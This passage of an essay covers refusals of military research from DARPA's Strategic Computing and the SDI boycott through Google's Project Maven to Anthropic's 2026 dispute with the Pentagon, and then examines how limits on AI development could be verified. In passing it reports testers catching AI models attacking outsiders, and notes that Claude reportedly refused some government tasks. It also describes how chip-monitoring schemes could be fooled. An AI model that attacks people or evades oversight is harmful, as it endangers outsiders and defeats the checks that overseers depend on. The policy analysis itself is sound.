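But the government owned the paper, and Wiener told the researcher to ask the government for it. He admitted that he could only protest "pro forma", and the United States went on to build guided missiles. He could withhold his future ideas more effectively, since nobody else had them yet, but a missile programme relies on the work of many people.

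### A billion dollars for machine intelligence

In October 1983 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, announced an early military programme for something like general-purpose AI. DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) described the aim as "a broad line of machine intelligence technology". The planners wanted computers that could see, understand speech and reason like human experts, in forms that engineers could combine "in countless ways for diverse applications".

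They gave a recent battle as one reason. A computerised radar was supposed to track aircraft automatically, but the enemy, who owned the same radar, sent planes in groups of four that suddenly split in four directions. The radar kept following the middle of each group until it had lost all four planes. The fix was simple, but the soldiers couldn't make it themselves, so programmers at home had to write new software and fly it out, which took several days. DARPA wanted machines that could adapt to surprises like this one.

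DARPA planned to spend about $600 million on its Strategic Computing programme over five years, including $50 million in the first year, $95 million in the second and $150 million in the third. According to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding, the programme had cost about $1 billion by 1993.

Fear of Japan helped DARPA sell its Strategic Computing Initiative to Congress. Japan had announced a programme to build intelligent computers, the Fifth Generation, which alarmed some members. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, visited Japan with colleagues, and they concluded that the Japanese were far behind. Cooper later admitted that he had still used the Japanese threat "unabashedly" in private talks with members of Congress. His admission is a good reason to be cautious when an agency that wants money describes a rival's progress.

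The main opposition came from Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), which grew out of a mailing list about nuclear war that researchers at a Xerox laboratory in California started in 1981. *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020), a history of the group, describes how its leaders based a moral argument on their technical knowledge. In 1984 three of them wrote that AI systems, like all computer systems, "may act inappropriately in unanticipated situations". They concluded that nobody should let such systems make decisions when a mistake could be devastating.

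This directly challenged DARPA, which was promising machines that would cope with those situations. CPSR also objected to weapons that could kill without a human decision. It had grounds for concern, because DARPA's planners imagined autonomous vehicles on "reconnaissance and attack missions" and expected missile defence to rely almost completely on automation.

Few researchers refused to take part. Some computer scientists turned down military money, and working at Xerox was one way to avoid the pressure to apply for it. But most of the field welcomed Strategic Computing, because Congress was adding new money and nobody had to lose a grant to pay for it. According to Roland and Shiman, CPSR's opposition even raised the programme's credibility in the Pentagon. Officers also saw walking war machines in the plan, but they liked the idea. Congress approved the money, and Reagan signed the bill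 in December 1983.

Two eminent computer engineers, Frederick Brooks and Robert Everett, had more access because they sat on a Pentagon advisory panel, but they were no more successful. They doubted that AI was as close to being useful as DARPA claimed, and the panel recorded their dissent in December 1984, a year into the programme.

DARPA had chosen three military projects to show what the technology could do:

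| Project | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous land vehicle | Finding its own way across country on reconnaissance | Cancelled |
| Pilot's associate | Helping a pilot in combat | Cancelled after producing some useful components |
| Battle management | Helping naval commanders plan | Two planning programs for the navy |

The programme fell short mainly because its schedule depended on discoveries that nobody had made yet. The designers of the land vehicle had to start work before anyone knew how to make a computer see, and the researchers never found a method that reliably turned camera data into a picture of the surroundings. They also failed to combine the many techniques for imitating human experts into one general system. At least seven people ran DARPA during those ten years, and budget cuts in the mid-1980s badly hurt the programme. By the end of the decade its managers had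 quietly turned from machine intelligence to faster computers.

Some of the narrower work succeeded. Speech recognition research met or exceeded its goals, and some people say the logistics program DART (Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool) was useful enough in the 1991 Gulf War to repay everything the programme had spent on AI.

CPSR was therefore largely right about the technology of its time, but DARPA gave up on machine intelligence because the research failed, not because anyone refused to do it. The objection that a weapon won't work no longer applies if engineers later get it to work. CPSR also objected to letting machines decide whom to kill, and that objection does not depend on how good the machines are.

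### The boycott of missile-defence money

In March 1983, Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars", a plan to shoot down Soviet nuclear missiles, partly from space. By 1985, its managers were recruiting universities. Physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois responded with a pledge "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds", which the American Physical Society has reprinted. The signatories believed that even if the individual projects were harmless, Congress would think the programme was scientifically sound if well-known universities took the money.

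By May 1986 about 3,700 academics and 2,800 graduate students had signed, including 57 percent of the staff of the country's top 20 physics departments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists’ ‘Star Wars’ Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*. John Kogut, in *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program*, later counted nearly 7,000 signatures from more than 110 departments. Kogut was one of the organisers, so he had an interest in a high number, but a telephone poll of 549 randomly chosen physicists also found they opposed SDI by almost two to one.

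Some opponents of SDI disliked the boycott. Jack Ruina, in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, had deep concerns about the programme's goals but urged "extreme caution" about restraining university research and pressuring colleagues. The pledge bound only those who signed it, but a young physicist in a department where most of the professors had signed might have hesitated to apply for SDI money.

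The software expert David Parnas was on a panel that advised SDI's managers on computing. He resigned in 1985 because he thought the programme's goals "cannot be attained". Nobody could test the software under real conditions before a nuclear attack, and he did not believe that programmers could be sure such large and complex software would work the first time. He did not share all of CPSR's objections to military computing, which made him harder to dismiss as a pacifist. His resignation letter also described why other experts stayed. He could see "the dollar figures dazzling everyone", and some of the panel's first speakers were delighted to have such difficult problems to work on.

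The government had little trouble finding replacements. About 3,000 scientists and engineers had asked about the university money in the spring of 1985, and companies and government laboratories did most of SDI's work anyway. Finn and DuPont put the programme's cost at $22 billion over eight years. The computer scientist Jon Jacky points out in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons* that nobody ever built the shield.

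However, the signatories mainly wanted to persuade the public and Congress, rather than to leave SDI short of physicists. Congress repeatedly gave the programme less than Reagan requested. The boycott probably helped, because members who wanted to cut the budget could cite thousands of physicists. But members were also worried about a large deficit and wanted to protect an arms-control treaty, so it is hard to say how much of the reduction was due to the boycott.

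### Google and Project Maven

In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, and around a dozen resigned. That June, Google's managers announced that they would not renew the contract, and according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, they adopted principles that ruled out many kinds of military work. The principles included a pledge not to build AI for weapons.

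The employees had a kind of power that the physicists lacked. Google would have struggled to replace thousands of engineers, and Maven was a tiny part of its business, so its managers had good reason to give in, and they changed the company's policy. The Pentagon had no such reason to drop the project and gave the work to other contractors. The data company Palantir now supplies the command system that Maven has become.

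Google's new policy did not last either. In February 2025, less than seven years after making it, the company removed the weapons pledge from its principles. Its AI chief, Demis Hassabis, and a colleague justified the change by saying that countries were competing to lead in AI and that democracies should lead. By the end of that year, Google's Gemini was the first model on GenAI.mil. A company can withdraw such a promise whenever its managers change their minds, so the staff would have had to win the same argument again in a much less favourable market.

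### The two uses Anthropic refused

Anthropic wanted to work with the Pentagon, unlike the Google employees. It had a $200 million contract and was the first leading AI company to put models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). The Pentagon began using its model, Claude, in March 2025 under a policy written for government customers. Six months later, the Pentagon asked for the right to "all lawful uses", according to Anthropic's appeals court petition, described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

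Anthropic gave up most of its conditions. The restrictions originally filled 25 pages, according to Hindustan Times' *US AI arms race*, a summary of New York Times reporting. By the end only two remained, and the Pentagon rejected both a ban on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and a ban on having it operate fully autonomous weapons.

On 27 February 2026 Trump and Hegseth announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared the company a "supply chain risk". The Pentagon's chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove its products and told contractors not to use them in Pentagon work. The ban went well beyond cancelling a contract, although other government departments could still buy from Anthropic.

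The Pentagon quickly found a replacement in OpenAI. Within days, OpenAI said its own contract would include safeguards, particularly against surveillance of Americans (Kristina Irion, *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans. What About Everyone Else?*, 2026). ChatGPT and xAI's Grok also joined Gemini on GenAI.mil.

If OpenAI's safeguards have any effect, Anthropic's refusal may have changed the terms on which OpenAI replaced it. Irion doubts the safeguards will work. She thinks that only limits built into the model could reliably prevent mass surveillance, and that companies won't build them because it would be bad for business. She also points out that neither company's limits on surveillance protect foreigners, whom American law barely protects from American spying.

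### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two different laws to designate Anthropic, and the company challenged each in a separate court:

| | California district court | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Ruling | Unlawful (27 August) | Lawful, by 2 votes to 1 (25 September) |
| Was it punishment for speech? | Yes | No, it followed from the failed contract talks |
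| Effect | Permanent injunction | The Pentagon may keep its ban |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the first law covers sabotage or subversion by an adversary, not a company that openly enforces the terms of its contract. She also found that officials had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that the judge saw no meaningful threat to national security in the company's products.

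The second law is broader and covers the risk that any person will "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. Anthropic argued that "manipulate", given the words listed with it, must also mean something malicious. Two of the three appeals judges disagreed. They decided that Anthropic manipulates Claude's design when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, and that the case depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

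Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She did not think the law was meant for "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as Formosa Deportiva quotes her.

The majority's reading seems too broad, because every developer trains its model to refuse some requests. It would also apply to the limits that Irion thinks are the only reliable ones, since they too would be part of the model's design. In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics company that won't send staff into a war zone without enough protection would also be a supply chain risk. The firm advises contractors, so it has reason to emphasise such dangers, but the majority's reasoning does not clearly rule them out.

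For now, Anthropic's victory in California makes little practical difference to contractors. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) advises them to treat the ban as active. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request (Foretek, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, 2026). On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

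### Who should decide what the military may do

The government's best argument is that the president and Congress, whom voters elect, should decide what the armed forces may do, rather than Anthropic's unelected chief executive, Dario Amodei. A company that makes military aircraft does not choose their targets. If every supplier added its own rules, commanders would have to plan around the opinions of several companies.

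There is also a practical worry that a soldier relying on a model may discover mid-operation that it won't carry out an order. The appeals judges thought the Pentagon "reasonably feared" this. They cited cases in which Claude had reportedly refused government tasks, though Anthropic later resolved those problems. By then, the government had dropped its claim that the company could alter the government's version of Claude after delivery.

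Limiting a model to lawful uses is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, however, because the officials who want to use the model can often change the rules. A company that agrees to all lawful uses is therefore also agreeing to any use those officials later make lawful. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, for example, requires only "appropriate" human judgment, and Trump has ordered the department to rewrite it.

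The democratic argument also doesn't justify everything the government did. It implies that Anthropic shouldn't decide whether the United States has autonomous weapons, but not that the company has to help make them. The Pentagon could have ended the contract and bought from OpenAI, which would have left elected officials in full control of military policy. Instead, it banned its contractors from using Claude in their work for the department, which makes other companies less likely to refuse.

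### When there is no other supplier

A refusal is most likely to hold a government back if nobody else can do the work. As an invented example, if four companies have a good enough model and each independently has a 50 percent chance of refusing a particular use, the chance that all four refuse is 0.5⁴, or about 6 percent. If only one company has such a model, the chance that the government is refused outright is 50 percent. Real companies don't decide independently, since a ban on one frightens the others, while a joint refusal would be safer for each company than refusing alone.

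Anthropic was briefly close to being the only supplier of AI that was very good at finding weaknesses in software. Its Mythos model was so good at this that the NSA kept testing it during the ban. The Air Force also suspended its order that contractors remove Anthropic's products, though it could reinstate the order depending on the litigation. According to Hindustan Times, a senior official who had recently left the government compared giving up Mythos entirely to "unilateral disarmament".

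But the Pentagon did not accept Anthropic's two conditions in return. The NSA has used Mythos to look for weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, a use that neither condition forbids. Anthropic got a partial exception to the ban because nobody else could match its model, but it got no say over autonomous weapons. It also lost that advantage within about five months, when the open-weight GLM-5.3 reached similar abilities.

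### Calls to slow everyone down

If one company's refusal mostly helps its competitors, people who want less dangerous AI have a reason to ask the government to restrain every company. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" the automated development of AI. The signers did not threaten to stop work.

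Amodei went further on 12 September, writing, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." MeriTalk reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk supported calls for a slowdown. In November Amodei proposed a law that would require leading companies to assess their models' risks and allow outside testing. It might also require them to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposed a general pause.

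Trump described opposition to AI and data centres as a "SICK conspiracy". Axios reported in December that David Sacks, a Trump adviser, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". He meant that the companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competition.

The charge is plausible because Anthropic and OpenAI can afford testers and lawyers more easily than a new company can, and a slowdown could preserve their lead. Telling the public that a product is dangerously powerful also advertises it. But a rule that applied only to the most advanced models would delay the leading companies while leaving smaller competitors free to catch up. If Chinese companies did not also wait, a 90-day delay could use up nearly all of the 93-day lead that Raschka measured over the best open-weight model.

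Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is some evidence that the company means what it says, because it lost a $200 million contract and access to other defence work by insisting on its two conditions. The dispute is weaker evidence about Altman and Musk, whose companies took the Pentagon's business. The employees who signed the letter may own shares in their companies, but most of them would gain less from weaker competition than their chief executives would.

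Even if all these people are acting out of self-interest, their warnings could still be true. The testers who caught models attacking outsiders in July worked for the British government, not for an AI company. The executives could make their position more convincing by observing the proposed waiting period before any law requires it, although the first company to do so would risk falling behind the others.

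## Whether limits on military AI could be verified

The US government might be more willing to accept a slowdown if it could verify that Chinese companies were slowing down too. Verification is difficult partly for technical reasons and partly because inspectors who look closely enough to detect cheating may also learn how to attack or overtake the country they are inspecting.

### What inspectors learn by accident

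Countries could often save money by agreeing to limit their weapons, but they seldom do. A country could remove the fear that it will cheat by letting foreign inspectors go anywhere at any time. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) think governments refuse because the inspectors would also see things that help an enemy, such as weak defences or the layout of a base.

Iraq, for example, had suspended its programmes to build weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but went on obstructing the most intrusive inspections. Saddam Hussein feared that the United States would use what inspectors saw to help overthrow him. This obstruction meant inspectors could never reassure the world that the programmes had ended, which contributed to the invasion of 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed how weak its forces were, while France would not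 trust limits on Germany without inspections. The great powers did manage to limit battleships, which spies could count without a government's permission.

A deal therefore has to meet two requirements. Inspections must be likely enough to catch cheating, but they must not reveal so much that the other side would rather exploit the information than keep the deal. In a simple model of the first requirement, a country gains *G* if it cheats unnoticed and loses *L* if inspectors catch it. The country can expect to lose by cheating if the chance of detection is above *G*/(*G* + *L*). If *G* is three times *L*, that chance must be above 75 percent. If the country can't safely allow inspections with more than a 60 percent chance of detecting cheating, no deal is possible.

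Coe and Vaynman also show that if inspections revealed nothing except cheating, two rational governments could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. Much of the research on verifying limits on AI is an attempt to design inspections of this kind.

### Two conditions

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, examined 24 technologies that countries have used to arm themselves, and found that two conditions matter:

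- how easily outsiders can tell military use from civilian use
- how deeply the technology is built into the armed forces and the economy

If outsiders can't tell the uses apart, inspectors have to look more closely. If the technology is everywhere, a close look reveals more secrets. Nuclear material, chemicals and AI are all hard to sort into military and civilian, but they differ in how widely people use them:

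| Technology | Telling military from civilian use | How widely armed forces use it | How widely the economy uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear material | Hard | Narrowly | Narrowly |
| Chemicals | Hard | Narrowly, as a weapon | Very widely |
| AI | Hard | Increasingly widely | Increasingly widely |

The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, which is why the Acheson-Lilienthal plan would have forbidden countries to own one. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries may own such plants if they let inspectors in. They could accept inspections because a nuclear plant has little to do with the rest of a country's military activities. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviets would use inspectors to steal secrets from their nuclear industry, but said nothing about wider military secrets.

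Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for the worst combination, a technology that is widely used and whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. Anti-satellite weapons fall into this category, and attempts to ban them failed three times between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and the Soviets wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon. The Reagan administration told Congress that inspections might help but would reveal too much about other American uses of space. The only treaty covering a dead-zone technology is the ban on biological weapons, which has no inspectors.

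Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall into the dead zone too. Any sign of what a system is for would lie deep in its code, and governments would not want rivals reading code that they also use elsewhere. Vaynman and Volpe suggest agreements that limit how countries use such technology instead of what they possess, although others could then detect a violation only after the damage was done.

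That verdict treats AI as a single technology, but one of Coe and Vaynman's comparisons suggests a way to divide it. They think a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs is easier to verify than a ban on turning that material into bombs. Producing the material takes a long time and a few large plants, while making the bombs is quick, could happen on any of many military bases, and looks much like testing conventional explosives. Creating a powerful AI model may be more like producing the material, and putting the model to military use more like making the bombs.

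### Inspecting chemical plants

Some makers of ink and textile dyes use thiodiglycol, which a chemist can turn into mustard gas in one step. No government would agree to ban it, so the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a system for watching it and similar substances:

1. Each country declares its chemical weapons and the civilian plants that handle listed chemicals above a set quantity, which for thiodiglycol is one tonne a year.
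2. Inspectors visit the larger plants, which for thiodiglycol means those above ten tonnes a year, and compare the company's records with its equipment.
3. They may analyse samples on the spot. To protect trade secrets, they can run the instrument in a mode that reports only chemicals relevant to the treaty.
4. If one country suspects another of hiding something, it can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site at short notice. The host may cover up equipment and papers that have nothing to do with the suspicion.

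Armies had kept chemical weapons in a few specialised units, so inspecting a dye factory revealed little about their tanks or aircraft. Inspections posed a greater risk to chemical companies, and Vaynman and Volpe found that the companies pressed for limits on them to protect trade secrets. An inspection using the instrument that reports only relevant chemicals comes close to the ideal in Coe and Vaynman's theory.

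Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention have worked well for weapons that governments declared, but much less well for weapons they hid. By July 2023 inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 70,000 tonnes. Syria joined in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes, but international investigators later held its government responsible for a sarin attack in 2017. Challenge inspections were supposed to deal with hidden weapons, yet nobody had carried one out by 2025. A government that demanded one and found nothing would embarrass itself and might provoke a demand in return.

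### How to check on computing power

Most proposals for verifying limits on AI rely on monitoring chips, because they are physical objects that only a few factories can make. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, most of them at RAND, divides the task much as chemical weapons inspectors do. Inspectors have to confirm both that a country is using its declared chips as it claims and that it has no large collection of undeclared ones, because a rational cheat would exploit the weaker check.

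Under a chip register, factories would record each advanced chip, and its owners would report every sale and move. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think this is more reliable than searching for secret data centres, since someone breaking the agreement could divide the work among many small buildings. Governments could also estimate a chip's location by measuring how long its signals take to reach servers around the world, but anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake its location. Governments would also have to find chips that smugglers have already moved, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes watching repair shops and smuggling networks.

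**Data-centre inspection.** Inspectors would count the chips in each building, compare the total with the register and install cameras to make sure none are removed. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start this immediately if they agreed to let each other's inspectors in. Inspections would show where the chips are but not what they are used for.

**Power monitoring.** Chips draw more electricity when they work harder, so meters could help inspectors estimate how much computing a data centre has done and compare it with what its owner has declared. Meters are easy to buy, but researchers still have to work out how much power each kind of job should draw. Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could tell from power use alone whether a data centre was training a model or answering customers' questions if a government was trying to disguise the work.

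Some chips have a feature called secure boot, which is meant to let them run only approved system software. That software could keep a signed log of the chip's work. Another feature, confidential computing, could let inspectors run an agreed test on a model and receive only a pass or a fail, without seeing the model. Nvidia already offers a version of this feature, and Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted the approach with Anthropic. Baker and colleagues expect that a capable government could break today's versions.

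Inspectors could instead attach their own devices to the cables between chips, or save samples of a job and rerun parts of it to see whether the results match. This would require a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one kind of secure add-on processor in less than two years. Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026) describes two companies working on related tools. Lucid Computing is writing software that would give inspectors a yes-or-no result on whether a chip is training a model, and Amodo Design's tool reruns parts of a job. Neither tool can detect training in a data centre that inspectors don't know about.

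**Whistleblowers and interviews.** A large AI project needs researchers, technicians and cooling maintenance staff, any of whom might report a violation. Governments could set up protected reporting channels and interview staff without new technology. This method works best when many people know about the violation and some object. It is probably weaker in a country where informants risk prison, though inspectors could also compare interviews for inconsistencies.

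Baker and colleagues conclude that six fairly independent methods, including spying, could eventually make governments confident that others are complying. For now, the methods that rely on people are closest to ready, and a determined government could probably get around the hardware-based methods.

### A large run and a small one

Whether inspectors could notice a computing job depends largely on its size. Suppose a developer trains a frontier model with 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's revoked executive order, on chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. One chip does about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days, so the developer would need about 29,000 chips to finish in that time.

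An army then adapts the finished model to pick out military targets, using 10²² operations. With 100 of the same chips, this takes 250,000 seconds, or about three days:

| | Training the model | Adapting it |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 10²⁶ | 10²² |
| Chips | 29,000 | 100 |
| Time | 100 days | 3 days |
| Power, at an assumed 1.4 kilowatts per chip with cooling | 40 megawatts | 0.14 megawatts |

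The training run needs an industrial site, a large power supply and a delivery of chips that ought to show up in a register, while the adaptation would need only a small part of an ordinary data centre. If inspectors could account for 99 percent of the work done by the 29,000 chips over those 100 days, the remaining 1 percent would be enough to adapt about 100 models. Hiding a whole training run in gaps of that size would take 100 data centres with 29,000 chips each.

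Baker and colleagues accept this limit, because their methods are meant for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. They list restrictions on military models among the rules inspectors might check, but add that small-scale AI may be enough for many narrow military purposes. An army might not even have to adapt a model, because an officer could ask a chatbot to choose targets, which uses almost no computing power.

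*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how American and Soviet inspectors solved a similar problem with missiles. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by detecting neutrons from their warheads. Nobody has an equivalent for AI. A model that selects targets and one that sorts holiday photographs are both files of numbers, and researchers cannot yet analyze those numbers well enough to prove what a model will do.

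A limit on creating frontier models would therefore be much easier to check than a limit on their military use. This is a problem for people who favour limiting use because it asks less of governments. Countries have their own reasons to keep the most promising limit on use, a ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons. For most other military uses, each side would largely have to take the other's word.

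Even the advantage of limiting creation would shrink over time. If the computing power needed for a given performance keeps halving every eight months, a developer could match the 29,000-chip model with about 3,600 chips after two years and about 450 after four. Inspectors would have to keep lowering the threshold and visiting smaller sites. Developers are also learning to spread a training run over several sites, so inspectors might have to watch even a site with 5,000 chips. Baker and colleagues see verification as a way to watch the most advanced models while governments prepare defences against what those models can do. They don't think it could hold back a particular ability for ever.

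### Whether a superintelligence project would stand out

Katzke and Futerman agree that a treaty on AI in general would probably fail, but they think a treaty on superintelligence would meet both of Vaynman and Volpe's conditions. A project to build it would need the largest data centres, which satellites can see. No economy would depend on the project until it succeeded. A government could also keep its training centres separate from the computers that run its army's AI, so inspectors would learn little about the army. Katzke and Futerman concede that this would be harder if developers could spread training over many sites or do it with far less computing power.

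Their claim is weaker because governments are not alone in attempting such projects. Companies now build the most powerful models, and they build them for sale. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan described American data centres with hundreds of thousands of AI chips and put the four largest companies' planned spending for the year at $650 billion. With 300,000 of the chips in the example above, a company could finish the 10²⁶ run in under ten days. A secret superintelligence project would look much the same in a satellite picture as a data centre where a company was training a chatbot.

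Katzke and Futerman are right that the largest projects stand out from most civilian AI, but a military project of that size would not stand out from the largest commercial ones. An agreement could avoid this problem by limiting the size of every training run, whoever paid for it. Inspectors would then have to measure each run but not guess its purpose. However, this would require a much greater sacrifice, because the limit would apply to companies' best commercial models as well as any Pentagon project.

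The economy already depends on the data centres, though not on superintelligence. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* points out that one cluster of chips may serve researchers, customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces. An inspector who measured a training run there could also learn how quickly the country can assemble computing power and which sites do secret work. Separate buildings would help, as Katzke and Futerman suggest, but not with the national computing centres that the Pentagon plans for training models on classified data, because the training itself would be secret.

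### Proposals and objections

The most ambitious proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Countries, led by the United States and China, would cap the computing power used in each training run and gather their chips into declared sites that inspectors monitor. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, describes a scheme whose main parts are simple devices installed in data centres and one jointly checked centre that could test work without exposing it. The report rates the prospects for detailed rules on AI in mobile weapons much lower, and expects such rules to meet "severe political challenges".

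Sceptics object that a government could fool the monitoring equipment, for example by faking a chip's workload or changing its data with a laser. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* answers that nobody has to wait for better equipment, because the United States and China could place human inspectors inside each other's AI laboratories, which it calls "Whole-Lab Inspection".

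Inspectors with that much access probably would notice a forbidden training run. They would also learn the training methods that American officials most want to keep from China, some of which a person could pass on in a phone call. Whole-Lab Inspection therefore meets Coe and Vaynman's first requirement by giving up much of the second. A government that was more afraid of the technology than of its rival might accept it, but neither Trump nor Hegseth has sounded as if he feels that way.

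War on the Rocks considers a more modest bargain, in which each country would declare its large training runs in advance and let the other monitor them, without any cap. Even this could leak secrets, because a series of harmless-looking reports about chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if a rival used AI to combine them with satellite pictures and job advertisements. Better AI would help inspectors catch cheating, but it would also help them infer things they weren't meant to know. The inspected country would also have to worry about what future systems might extract from old records.

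The article proposes that inspectors collect only what they need to judge compliance, in a form the other side can check. The chemical inspectors' restricted instruments do roughly this, which suggests the idea is sound. But chemicals have known signatures, and nobody has yet found a signature for a forbidden use of AI.

Verification may depend more on politics than on equipment. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, but the United States wanted seven. They never agreed, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspectors. War on the Rocks treats both numbers as political judgments about how much doubt to accept. With superintelligence, as in Katzke and Futerman's game, the amount of doubt a government will accept depends on how much it fears being at its rival's mercy.

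China also distrusts Western monitoring technology, according to Free Times. China rebuked Nvidia in 2025 after American lawmakers suggested tracking AI chips and disabling them remotely. It could be hard for China to tell a chip that reports its location to inspectors from one that reports it to the Pentagon. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers published on 24 November, therefore discusses how the two countries could develop methods that both trust. It acknowledges that some methods are much less mature than others.

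The think tank IFP wants the US government to use its talks with China to prepare such measures. But Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that neither government has put one body clearly in charge of evaluating frontier AI, so it is unclear who would negotiate the details or receive the inspectors' reports. Meanwhile, companies are installing hundreds of thousands of chips that a capable government could probably tamper with. Inspectors might later have to fit these chips with extra devices or ask the owners to replace them.

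## How far the earlier cases apply to AI

The atomic bomb, the hydrogen bomb and anthrax weapons are well known partly because somebody built them. Few people remember the weapons that governments decided against, so anyone who judges the chances of restraint from the famous cases may be too pessimistic. Comparing many cases can help correct for this.

### Technologies that nobody built

Matthijs Maas, who studied AI governance at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, has collected about 160 candidate cases in which people delayed a technology, decided against it or gave it up after developing it. He included decisions by single countries, agreements between several, and restraint that outsiders imposed. He rated how strong the restraint was and how well each case might apply to AGI, though he calls these ratings subjective.

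*Paths Untaken* (2022), Maas's Verfassungsblog essay on the project, describes some delays that were nearly accidental. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Other decisions were deliberate. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological "death dust". Nobody built the ten-gigaton bomb that Edward Teller planned, which would have been about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Governments considered or started between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them.

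Some projects ended because officials thought the technology would not work, would cost too much or would duplicate something they already had. Others ended because of political instability, rivalry between departments or diplomatic bargaining. Maas found only a few cases in which people seem to have held back because of the risks, a treaty, their country's reputation or public pressure. He says that many of the 160 cases still need much more analysis, and that the list is no reason to be highly optimistic about restraint on AI.

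The list is hard to interpret because of two opposite biases. A weapon that nobody built leaves few records, so Maas has probably missed many cases. But governments also drop ideas that were never any good, and this can look like restraint. Maas worries more about the missing cases, and thinks people are too quick to assume that an abandoned technology was useless. Yet his examples include DARPA's Strategic Computing programme, which gave up on machine intelligence because the research failed. They also include Excalibur, a plan for an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion. Its inventors never showed that it would work as a weapon, and AI Impacts, a research group with a similar list, puts it among the cases it has not investigated.

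A list of cases in which governments held back also cannot show how common restraint is, because it omits the cases in which they did not. Holding back from 160 tempting technologies would be normal if governments had faced 200 of them, but rare, at 1 percent, if they had faced 16,000.

The most informative cases therefore involve weapons known to work. After August 1945, no government could doubt that an atomic bomb would explode, so a country that could build one and chose not to must have had a reason other than doubt that it would work.

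### Why only nine countries have nuclear weapons

In 1960 Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote that no country had yet resisted making atomic weapons once it was physically able to. Three years later President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. His defence secretary had given him a list of eight that might build them within ten years: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Four of them did, including South Africa, which later dismantled its six bombs. Today nine countries have nuclear weapons, and about two dozen others keep some ability to build them.

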